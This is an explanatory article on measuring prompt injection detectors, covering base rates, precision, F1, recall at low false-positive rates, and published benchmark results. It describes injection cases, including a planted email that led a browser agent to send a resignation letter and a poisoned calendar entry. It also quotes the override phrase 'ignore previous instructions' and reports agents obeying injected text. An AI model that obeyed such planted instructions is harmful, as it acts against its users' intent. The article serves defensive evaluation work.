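# Evaluation metrics for rare-event detectors such as prompt injection classifiers

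## What a prompt injection detector does and how its errors are counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model. The attacker places instructions in the model's input that the model may follow instead of those from its user or developer. A prompt injection detector is a classifier that checks the input before it reaches the model and flags anything that seems to contain an injection. As with a test for a rare disease, almost every case is negative, so the detector's quality is harder to measure than that of a classifier whose two classes are about equally common.

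OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a typical case. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a language model that can click, type and send mail on the user's behalf. In a demonstration, an automated attacker that OpenAI had trained planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated its text as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

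The attack works because of how applications assemble a model's input. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summarizing program that joins its own prompt ("provide a concise summary of the following passage") to the user's passage and sends both as one string. If the passage ends with a line telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and print a certain word, the model may print the word. Both instructions reach the model as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instruction from the one in the passage.

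In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the prompt. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in outside material that the model will read later, such as an email, a document or a calendar invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, distinguish the two by the user's role, which is attacker in a direct injection and victim in an indirect one. They demonstrated 14 indirect attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, using invitations, emails and shared documents. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) reproduces an ordinary-looking poisoned calendar entry, whose description mentions meeting clients and then adds a "TODO" to email a short greeting to a stranger's address. Criminals have adopted the method too. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported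 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people.

Developers define attacks differently, so a recall figure for one definition does not carry over to another. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, call text in a tool's output an injection when it instructs the agent to do something other than what the user requested. A note asking colleagues to bring a laptop to a workshop reads like a command but is benign under this definition. Text that resembles an attack without being one is called a hard benign input. Jacob and colleagues call a text benign if it contains no injection, even if it is toxic or breaks a provider's rules. They also distinguish injections from jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safety training. By contrast, PromptGuard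 2, the detector that Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) released for Meta in *LlamaFirewall*, targets explicit jailbreak techniques, including phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", whether they come from a user or a web page.

### Where the detector sits

In an agent, the detector usually sits between the tools and the model. In the setup that *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) describes, the agent calls a tool (such as an email search, a calendar lookup or a web page fetch), the detector reads the tool's output, and that output enters the model's context only if the detector passes it. If the detector flags the output, the system either drops it or stops the task and asks a human. In a simpler application, the detector reads each whole query, and the system refuses flagged queries.

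Developers can also block only part of the material. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini blocks its response completely if the classifiers find malicious instructions in all of the emails or files involved, filters out the unsafe content if they find them in only some, and otherwise answers as usual. In other systems, a flag doesn't block anything by itself. The detectors that Kale and Vishwanath study are first filters that send whatever they flag to a slower second check, such as a language model that reads the conversation.

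The effect of a false alarm depends on what the system does with flagged outputs. If it drops them, the task may fail. If it runs a second check, the false alarm uses computing time, which can add up. In simulated traffic with attacks in 1% of tool outputs, the conventionally trained filters in Kale and Vishwanath's experiments sent a median of 315,000 outputs per million to the second check at their default setting. At one second per check, these checks would take about 88 hours.

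The amount of harmless text a detector screens also depends on who runs it. An application developer can use one to screen a single product's traffic. A model provider would have to screen everything, including ordinary chat, which Jacob and colleagues treat as nearly always benign because people seldom attack themselves. The provider's detector therefore has far more chances to flag harmless text by mistake.

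### From text to score to decision

Most detectors belong to one of three kinds.

- A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model that its developers have trained further, on labelled examples, to sort texts into attacks and benign inputs. PromptGuard 2 is one; its larger version has 86 million parameters and takes about 92 milliseconds for a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a data-centre chip.
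- A prompted language model used as a judge is a general-purpose model that receives the text together with a written question, such as whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, the numbers which that model's layers compute as they process the text. It adds little cost, because the model computes those numbers anyway.

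The detector turns a text into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the detector rates an injection as more likely. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every input whose score is at or above it. For a probe, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule, with a strict inequality, as

flag the input if σ(f(X) + b) > τ

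where X stands for the activations, f is the function the probe has learned, b is a constant, σ is the logistic function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. (Their probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks, but the rule is the same for injections.)

A judge model can also produce a score. Liu asks the judge a yes-or-no question and uses the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" at the first generated token as the score. Kramár and colleagues have their prompted model return only a decision, so there is no threshold to adjust, and reducing false alarms requires rewriting the prompt or changing the model.

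Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign inputs that it flags. The recall and FPR at a given threshold make up the detector's operating point. Raising the threshold lowers recall and FPR or leaves them unchanged, because every input flagged at the higher threshold is also flagged at the lower one. How much recall falls depends on the detector.

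Raising a detector's threshold to limit false alarms can make it miss nearly all injections. Liu tested PIGuard, a fine-tuned encoder, on 585 benign and 432 injected tool outputs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in banking, travel, office and chat applications. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard flagged just under three quarters of the injected outputs and 20.0% of the benign ones. With the threshold raised to hold false alarms to 1%, it flagged 2.1% of the injected outputs. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a harmless tool output that confirmed a password update in two words, ignoring formatting, and no useful threshold can be set above that score because it is the top of the scale.

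### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Every input is either an attack or benign, and the detector either flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. A flagged attack is a true positive (TP), and a missed attack is a false negative (FN). A flagged benign input is a false positive (FP), or false alarm, and a benign input that passes is a true negative (TN). A table of the four counts is called a confusion matrix.

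Suppose a service reads 1,000,000 inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks. The base rate, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 0.01%. If the service's detector has 95% recall and a 1% FPR, it catches 95 of the attacks and misses 5. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 benign inputs and passes the other 989,901.

| | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 (TP) | 9,999 (FP) |
| Passed | 5 (FN) | 989,901 (TN) |
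| All | 100 | 999,900 |

Five standard measures come from these four cells.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of attacks that the detector flags |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of benign inputs that the detector flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of flagged inputs that are attacks |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly |
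| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Recall is also called the true-positive rate, detection rate or sensitivity. It uses only the attack column of the confusion matrix, and the false-positive rate (FPR) uses only the benign column, so neither changes merely because attacks become more or less common. Precision uses one cell from each column, so it changes with the base rate even if the detector stays the same. FPR is the share of benign inputs that trigger an alarm. It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false, which is 1 minus precision.

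F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall because it stays close to the smaller of the two. A detector with perfect precision and 2% recall has an F1 of about 0.04, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.51. In terms of counts, F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This formula excludes true negatives, the harmless inputs that the detector doesn't flag, which can dominate accuracy because each one counts as a correct classification.

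A detector can have high accuracy but low precision and recall. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), which compares guardrails against adversarial prompts in general, reports an accuracy of 0.961 for Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The classifier's recall is 0.497 and its precision 0.453, so it misses about half the attacks and more than half its alarms are false. Those two values give an F1 of 2 × 0.453 × 0.497 / 0.950 = 0.474, which matches the paper's table. If all these figures describe a single pooled test set, they imply a base rate of about 3.5%. A program that never flagged anything would then have had an accuracy of about 0.965 on that set, slightly higher than the classifier's, with a recall of zero.

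### What counts as one input

The formulas work for any unit: a prompt, a tool output, a document, a whole task. The rates they produce differ from one unit to the next, and a rate without its unit is hard to interpret. (A long document adds a unit of its own, since many detectors read it in pieces.)

Liu measured the same detectors by tool output and by task. He replayed 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attack in them, which gave 339 benign tool outputs, and counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its outputs. ProtectAI v2, another fine-tuned encoder, flagged 30.1% of the outputs and blocked 69.1% of the tasks. Most of the gap is simple arithmetic. If false alarms fall independently, a task with k outputs runs into at least one of them with probability

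1 − (1 − FPR)^k

and with the average of 3.5 outputs per task this comes to about 71%. But real false alarms need not be independent. Prompt Guard 1, an earlier Meta detector, flagged slightly more outputs, 31.9%, and blocked only 53.6% of the tasks, presumably because its false alarms were bunched together in fewer of them. So the task-level rate needs its own measurement.

Even a low FPR per input can lead to false alarms in a much larger share of tasks. Suppose the million daily inputs in the example are tool outputs and each task uses 20 of them, so the service handles 50,000 tasks a day. At a 1% FPR, if false alarms are independent, about 18% of tasks, or some 9,100 a day, would have at least one false alarm.

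### Detecting an injection and stopping an attack

A true positive in these counts is a flagged text that contains an injection, whether or not the injection would have worked. Kale and Vishwanath use labels that mark when the agent has just read injected text, regardless of whether it obeyed. In their AgentDojo runs with one standard attack template, agents built on six open models carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of cases, so most of the attacks would have failed without a detector.

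The attack success rate, which measures the whole system, is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what they wanted. With a blocking detector in place, an attack must get past the detector and then persuade the model. If these two events were independent, the five missed attacks a day in the example would lead to between 0.45 and 1.5 successful ones, at the obedience rates just given. However, they are often related. When Kale and Vishwanath tested their improved probes on applications absent from the training data, the agent had ignored most of the attacks that the probes missed, and for four of the six models, missed attacks succeeded against the agent far less often than caught ones. Recall over all attacks therefore understated how well the probes prevented harm. It can also overstate how well a detector like PromptGuard 2 does so, since the detector may not flag an injection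 that persuades the model without any jailbreak phrasing. Chennabasappa and colleagues allow for this by adding a second component that audits the agent's reasoning and halts it if its goal has shifted. They report the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo separately from the detector's recall.

The attack success rate can fall because the detector has improved or because developers have trained the underlying model to ignore injected instructions. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. Google simulates attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with and without a given defence, and compares the results.

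## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

In the example of a million daily inputs, the detector has 95% recall and a 1% FPR. It raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, so its precision is 0.94%. Benign inputs outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1, so a 1% FPR produces about 100 times as many false alarms as there are attacks.

### Bayes' rule for alarms

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a detector's precision from its recall, its FPR and the base rate. Let π stand for the base rate, R for recall and F for the FPR. A randomly chosen input is a flagged attack with probability πR and a flagged benign input with probability (1 − π)F. These two cases make up all the alarms, so

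precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is real are the number of real alarms for each false one, which is the first case divided by the second:

odds that an alarm is real = π / (1 − π) × R / F

The first factor, the base-rate odds, is the number of attacks per benign input. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the detector is to flag an attack than a benign input. In the example, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95, so the odds that an alarm is real are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the precision, again 0.94%.

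For half the alarms to be real, the odds that an alarm is real must equal 1, so the likelihood ratio must be 9,999. At 80% recall, this requires an FPR of 0.8 / 9,999, or about 0.008%. The detector would then catch 80 attacks and raise 80 false alarms a day. Even with perfect recall, the FPR could be no higher than about 0.01%.

Once recall is reasonably high, most further gains in precision have to come from lowering the FPR, because recall cannot exceed 100%. Raising the example detector's recall from 95% to 100% would increase its precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting its FPR from 1% to 0.1% would increase it to 8.7%.

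### Axelsson's argument

The argument entered computer security through work on intrusion detection systems, programs that search a computer's logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued, contrary to earlier thinking, that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system's performance. He expanded the argument in a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is judging a positive result without considering how rare the condition is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

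For his main calculation, he imagined a small installation with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With 70% recall at the same FPR, 58% would be real. With perfect recall and an FPR of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be.

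Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. The systems that looked for unusual behaviour had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, though he doubted how well those results would generalize. He concluded that a system's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance more than its ability to recognize intrusions. He also concluded that developers should judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions they expect to detect.

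Two of his inputs were less certain than his arithmetic. He called his base rates subjective and asked for measurements. He also assumed that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false, but he found no experiments on this in intrusion detection. He relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people would lose trust in an alarm before that point.

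### Precision of current detectors

Jacob and colleagues made the same argument for prompt injection detectors, and Shire and Kim (2026) quantified the effect in *PIDS-Bench*. They fine-tuned two encoders, DeBERTa-v3 and the smaller DistilBERT, and calculated each one's precision at its operating point for different ratios of benign inputs to attacks. As the ratio rises from 90:10 to 99:1 and then 999:1, DeBERTa-v3's precision falls from 0.893 to 0.431 and then 0.070, and DistilBERT's falls from 0.813 to 0.284 and then 0.038.

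The odds formula reproduces the DeBERTa-v3 figures. A precision of 0.893 means odds of 0.893 / 0.107, or 8.35. The base-rate odds at 90 to 10 are 1/9, so the likelihood ratio is 8.35 × 9, or about 75. At 999 to 1, the odds that an alarm is real are therefore 75 / 999 = 0.075, giving a precision of 0.075 / 1.075 = 0.070. At the running example's ratio of 9,999 to 1, the same detector's precision would be about 0.0075.

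These figures depend on which benign inputs are used to measure the FPR, because a detector's overall FPR is an average over easy and hard ones. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured this effect in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, using detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls after a session for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector, a logistic regression, flagged 77.1% of hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the others. If attackers hijack 2% of sessions, its precision is 7.6%, or 12.2 false alarms for each real one.

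In that test set, 27% of the benign sessions were hard cases. The detector flagged 38.7% of those and 11.8% of the ordinary ones. At the same 2% base rate, its precision would have been 11.7% if all the benign sessions had been ordinary and 3.9% if all had been hard. A precision figure should therefore come with a description of the benign traffic as well as a base rate.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, the part of LlamaFirewall that audits an agent's actions, with two language models as the judge. On AgentDojo, replacing Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 lowered recall slightly, from 90.0% to 88.3%, and cut the FPR from 17.3% to 3.8%. Precision at a 2% base rate rose from 9.6% to 32.0%. On AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark, the same replacement raised recall from 84.7% to 87.4% but also raised the FPR from 22.1% to 31.3%, and precision at that base rate fell from 7.3%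 to 5.4%. On both benchmarks, the change in the FPR determined whether precision rose or fell, as Axelsson's argument predicts.

### Why accuracy and F1 mislead

A program that never flags anything is 99.99% accurate on the million daily inputs, because it is wrong only about the 100 attacks. The example detector catches 95 of those attacks but is 99.0% accurate. The useless program scores higher because accuracy counts a false alarm as equal to a missed attack, and harmless inputs far outnumber attacks.

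F1 gives the useless program a score of zero, but it too depends on the mix of inputs. With r benign inputs for every attack, the formula becomes

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + rF)

On a balanced test set, r is 1 and the example detector's F1 is 1.90 / 1.96, or about 0.97. In deployment, r is 9,999 and its F1 is 1.90 / 101.94, or about 0.02. The detector is equally good at telling attacks from benign inputs in both cases.

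A balanced test can also favour the wrong detector. Suppose a second, stricter detector has 80% recall and the 0.008% FPR calculated above. On a balanced set, it looks clearly worse than the first detector, with an F1 of 0.89 against 0.97 and accuracy of 90% against 97%. In service, however, its F1 is 0.62, while the first detector's is 0.02. The second detector misses 15 more attacks a day but raises about 9,900 fewer false alarms.

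Published evaluations rarely use realistic proportions of attacks. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor agents. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In the main test set of PIDS-Bench, 53% of the samples are attacks, and DeBERTa-v3 has an F1 of 0.988. With 999 benign inputs per attack, the operating point implied by these figures would give an F1 of about 0.13.

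### When the base rate is unknown

One objection to reporting precision is that it depends on the base rate of attacks as well as on the detector. Nobody knows that rate in advance, and attackers can change it at any time. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how prompt injection detectors fail when attacks change, avoids the problem by using measures computed only on attacks or only on benign inputs, so the base rate cannot affect them. The study leaves practitioners to weight these measures by the base rate of their own service.

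The objection is correct about comparing detectors. Precision can even improve while security gets worse. If attackers sent 1,000 injections a day instead of 100, the example detector's precision would rise from 0.94% to 8.7%, but the number of missed attacks would also rise, from 5 to 50. An attacker could also lower precision by sending harmless text that resembles an attack, hoping that staff stop investigating. Axelsson mentions similar old advice for burglars, which is to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

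The number of alarms is little help in estimating the base rate. The example detector would raise about 10,000 alarms a day with no attacks and 10,094 with 100 attacks. If false alarms are independent, chance alone typically moves the daily count by about 100 in either direction. To estimate the number of attacks, someone would have to check the alarms, count the real ones and divide by the recall, which is itself an estimate that applies only to attacks like those in the test set.

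But an operator deciding whether to install the detector also needs to know what share of its alarms will be real, which recall and FPR alone don't show. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends calculating precision over a plausible range of base rates. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of phishing websites, does this with test sets at five base rates from 0.05% to 5%. A report on a prompt injection detector can give recall and FPR first, then a table like this one, which compares the two detectors from the example.

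| Base rate | Precision at 95% recall, 1% FPR | Precision at 80% recall, 0.008% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 0.94% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 0.09% | 9.1% |

The table assumes that recall and FPR stay the same as the base rate changes. That assumption is reasonable if only the number of attacks changes, but a wave of a new kind of attack would change recall too. Even so, a rough estimate of the base rate can be enough to make a decision using the table. An operator who believes that the base rate is between 0.001% and 0.1% can conclude that at least nine in ten of the first detector's alarms will be false.

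Operators can also raise the base rate by choosing what to screen. For impersonation in video and voice calls, Ho and colleagues suggest limiting some checks to high-value decisions. If 900,000 of the million daily inputs were ordinary chat without any injections, screening only the other 100,000 would raise the base rate to 0.1%. The detector would still catch 95 attacks, and if its FPR were the same on both kinds of input, its false alarms would fall from 9,999 to 999.

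### Weighing misses against false alarms

Precision doesn't say how many false alarms are worth accepting to stop one attack. That depends on what each error costs. If M is the cost of a missed attack and A the cost of a false alarm, then

expected cost per input = π × (1 − R) × M + (1 − π) × F × A

This simple version assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. If the two detectors in the table are treated as one detector with a low and a high threshold, the day's errors cost 5M + 9,999A at the low threshold and 20M + 80A at the high one. The low threshold costs less only if a missed attack costs more than about 660 times as much as a false alarm. Below about 105 times, the low threshold costs more than having no detector, which would cost 100M.

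If attacks were ten times as common, the low threshold would have the lower total cost once the cost ratio reached about 66. More frequent attacks and more costly misses favour a lower threshold, while more costly false alarms favour a higher one.

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single input. If the probability that it is an attack is p, passing it has an expected loss of pM and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p)A. Flagging has the lower expected loss when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed A / M. An operator for whom a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should flag any input with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack.

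A detector's score usually can't serve as p directly, because developers often train detectors on sets in which about half the examples are attacks. Suppose a score is well calibrated on such a set, so 99% of the inputs that score 0.99 are attacks. The odds of an attack at that score are then 99 to 1. Multiplying them by the example's base-rate odds of 1 to 9,999 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so an input that scores 0.99 in deployment has roughly a 1% chance of being an attack.

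For a score calibrated in this way, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is as follows.

| Base rate | A miss costs 10 false alarms | A miss costs 100 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.908 | 0.497 | 0.090 |
| 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| 0.01% | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

The common default threshold of 0.5 is best only where the cost ratio matches the ratio of benign inputs to attacks. Real scores also need correcting before anyone applies such a table. Shire and Kim found that both of their encoders were overconfident. They chose thresholds by maximizing F1 on a validation set that was 51% attacks, and the thresholds for five training runs of DeBERTa-v3 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A threshold that suits one trained model may therefore be wrong for the same model trained again.

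### When low precision is tolerable

Low precision matters little if a false alarm only triggers a quick second check. At one second per check, a second model would need about 2.8 hours of computing time to check the example detector's 10,094 daily alarms. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, it would pass on about 86 attacks and 100 false alarms, raising precision from 0.94% to 46%. The odds form gives the same result, since the second check multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio of 90. The calculation assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but in practice they may well misclassify the same text.

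Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, recommend sending uncertain cases to a more expensive model or to a person. The choice greatly affects cost. If people spent one minute on each of the 10,094 daily alarms, they would need 21 eight-hour shifts a day and would spend almost all of that time reviewing harmless text.

Low precision is much harder to accept when the system blocks whatever the detector flags. The example detector would then block about 105 harmless requests for every attack it stopped. Shire and Kim point out that when a language model refuses a harmless request, the user can sometimes get an answer by rephrasing it, but an input blocked by a detector never reaches the model. Akinrele and Gowda write that such interruptions reduce trust in the safeguard.

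The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the system protects. Ho and colleagues note that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a call back to confirm a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call. An agent could likewise ask its user to confirm a payment after a suspicious tool output, even if most of these warnings were false, because the question takes a few seconds and a fraudulent payment may be impossible to reverse. Refusing to summarize an ordinary email on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

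## Recall at a fixed low false-positive rate

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of attacks a detector catches while flagging a fixed share of benign inputs, usually 1% or less. It helps compare two detectors when one catches more attacks and the other raises fewer false alarms. Papers often write it as "TPR at 1% FPR". Unlike accuracy, precision and F1, it doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set.

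### How to compute it

The computation needs a score for every benign input and every attack in the test set.

1. Sort the benign scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the number of false alarms allowed, k = floor(FPR × n), where n is the number of benign inputs and "floor" means rounding down.
3. Set the threshold just above the benign score in place k + 1.
4. Count the attacks that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the number of attacks.

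For Liu's 585 benign tool outputs from AgentDojo, a 1% target FPR allows five false alarms, because 1% of 585 is 5.85. The threshold therefore goes just above the sixth-highest benign score. Suppose the six highest benign scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88. A threshold just above 0.88 flags the first five, for an actual FPR of 5/585, or 0.85%. It catches an attack that scores 0.90 and misses one that scores 0.88. A threshold of 0.91 would raise the same five false alarms but miss the attack at 0.90, so the procedure uses the lowest threshold that raises no more than five false alarms.

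The sixth-highest benign score alone sets this threshold. The 579 scores below it could all be 0.01 or all be 0.87 without changing it. A few unusual benign inputs can therefore greatly affect a detector's measured recall.

### Origins in research on privacy attacks

The practice came to prompt injection from work on membership inference, a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers should judge these attacks by their recall at very low FPRs, a measure already used in many areas of computer security. Here the attack is the classifier, and a false positive is an example it wrongly identifies as training data.

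Their main illustration was a simple attack that guesses an example was in the training data when the model's error on it is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test set, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where its guesses should have been most reliable. At an FPR of 0.1%, its recall was zero. Its accuracy came largely from images with large errors, which it could reliably identify as absent from the training data.

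Carlini and colleagues also described two hypothetical attacks that are both 50.05% accurate. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only the first threatens privacy. They recommended plotting recall against FPR on logarithmic scales and optionally summarizing the plot by recall at a fixed FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They preferred recall and FPR to precision because the share of members in the population is often unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026) describes low-FPR evaluation as the convention in recent work on membership inference.

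The two fields interpret recall at a low false-positive rate (FPR) differently. A membership inference attack that identifies 2% of members with almost no false positives is a serious breach because it exposes those people, even if it misses the other 98%. A prompt injection detector with 2% recall is nearly useless, since it needs high recall as well as a low FPR.

### PromptShield

Jacob and colleagues applied the idea to prompt injection, and believed they were the first to do so. They proposed choosing a tolerable FPR and then finding a threshold to match, instead of flagging every input that a classifier rates as more likely an attack than not. They used target FPRs of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

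The benign inputs in their benchmark, also called PromptShield, are chat messages and prompts from applications. They made most of the attacks by inserting instructions into application prompts. Some only add a new request at the end, some tell the model to ignore what came before, and others first supply a fake answer to the original task so that the model moves on to the attacker's. The training and test parts draw on different datasets and use different wordings for the "ignore" phrases. Jacob and colleagues fine-tuned their own detectors on 20,000 training examples, about half of them attacks, and tested them on about 24,000 others.

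At the default threshold of 0.5, Meta's original Prompt Guard caught 22.8% of the attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Reducing the FPR to about 1% required a threshold of 0.99988, and recall fell to 12.8%. Meta had reported 71% recall at 1% FPR on its own test data.

The table gives recall at each target for all the detectors.

| Detector | 1% FPR | 0.5% FPR | 0.1% FPR | 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
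| PromptShield (Llama 3.1 8B) | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
| PromptShield (DeBERTa-v3) | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 7.1% | 3.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

The largest PromptShield model leads partly because of its size and partly because of its training data. It has 8 billion parameters, while no rival detector has more than 279 million. At 1% FPR, the DeBERTa-v3 version, which is the same size as three of the rivals, has less than half the large model's recall but about twice InjecGuard's. Both versions also had the advantage of training on attacks that the same team built with the same kinds of template as most of the test attacks.

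At 1% FPR, the large model's recall rose from 62.0% with 1,000 training examples to 94.8% with 20,000. But at 0.05% FPR, its recall was slightly higher with 5,000 examples (50.7%) than with 20,000 (47.5%). Jacob and colleagues found that changing which examples they held out for validation altered the results, mostly at extremely low FPRs, so small differences in the last column may mean little.

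### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

PromptShield contains no tool outputs, which a detector in an agent has to read. Liu built a test from tool outputs and ran fifteen released detectors on it. Each AgentDojo task comes with a correct sequence of tool calls. Liu executed these calls without a language model and recorded the outputs. The simulated environment contained no attacks, so every output was benign and didn't need to be labeled.

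To create the attacks, he placed one of AgentDojo's attack texts everywhere an outsider could write and repeated the calls. He labelled an output injected if it differed from its clean version, and benign otherwise. He had first searched the outputs for the attack text, but AgentDojo re-wraps long text when it formats an output, so the search missed every instance of one multi-line attack. This mislabelled those outputs as benign, so a detector that correctly flagged them would have appeared to raise false alarms.

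Liu calculated recall at a 1% false-positive rate from the injected and benign outputs of three attack templates. The table also shows how each detector behaved at its default threshold in the 97 tasks without attacks.

| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | FPR at default threshold | Tasks blocked at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
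| Prismor | 72.2% | 6.5% | 17.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 61.1% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 60.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TestSavant | 27.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| JasperLS | 23.4% | 78.5% | 97.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 20.8% | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 9.5% | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 7.6% | 12.1% | 34.0% |
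| PIGuard | 2.1% | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.7% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 30.1% | 69.1% |

A low FPR at the default threshold doesn't guarantee good recall at 1% FPR. ProtectAI v1 flags only 3.5% of benign outputs by default, but those outputs score so high that raising the threshold enough to reach 1% FPR misses nearly every attack. JasperLS flags 78.5% of benign outputs by default, yet it catches 23.4% of attacks at 1% FPR because those attacks score higher than nearly all benign outputs. Its scores are therefore more useful than ProtectAI v1's for detecting attacks at this FPR, even though its default threshold is badly placed.

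The same distinction appeared when Liu removed the field names from the tool outputs. This cut PIGuard's default FPR from 20.0% to 6.7% on the 585 benign outputs, with almost no change in recall. At 1% FPR, however, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of the attacks, up from 2.1%. The change lowered many benign scores, but enough stayed very high that the 1% FPR threshold remained above most attack scores.

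Liu also prompted two general-purpose models to act as judges. At 1% FPR, Qwen2.5-7B caught 57.4% of attacks and Llama 3.1 8B caught 55.3%. He regards all these recall figures as upper bounds, because the attacks were fixed texts and an attacker who knew the detector could adapt. The detectors also rank differently on other benchmarks.

### When reasoning lowers recall

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning's Razor* that when a language model is used as a detector, letting it reason before answering can raise accuracy while lowering recall at 1% FPR. They tested this on recognizing unsafe text and on recognizing answers that make claims their source documents don't support, but not on prompt injection.

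Each model classified every text twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning. The score was always the probability the model assigned to the positive label, such as "Unsafe", relative to the negative one. On average over nine test sets, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned to recognize unsafe text caught 40.0% of it at 1% FPR without reasoning and 13.8% with reasoning. With reasoning, it caught 76.9% at the default threshold, but with an FPR of 15.3%.

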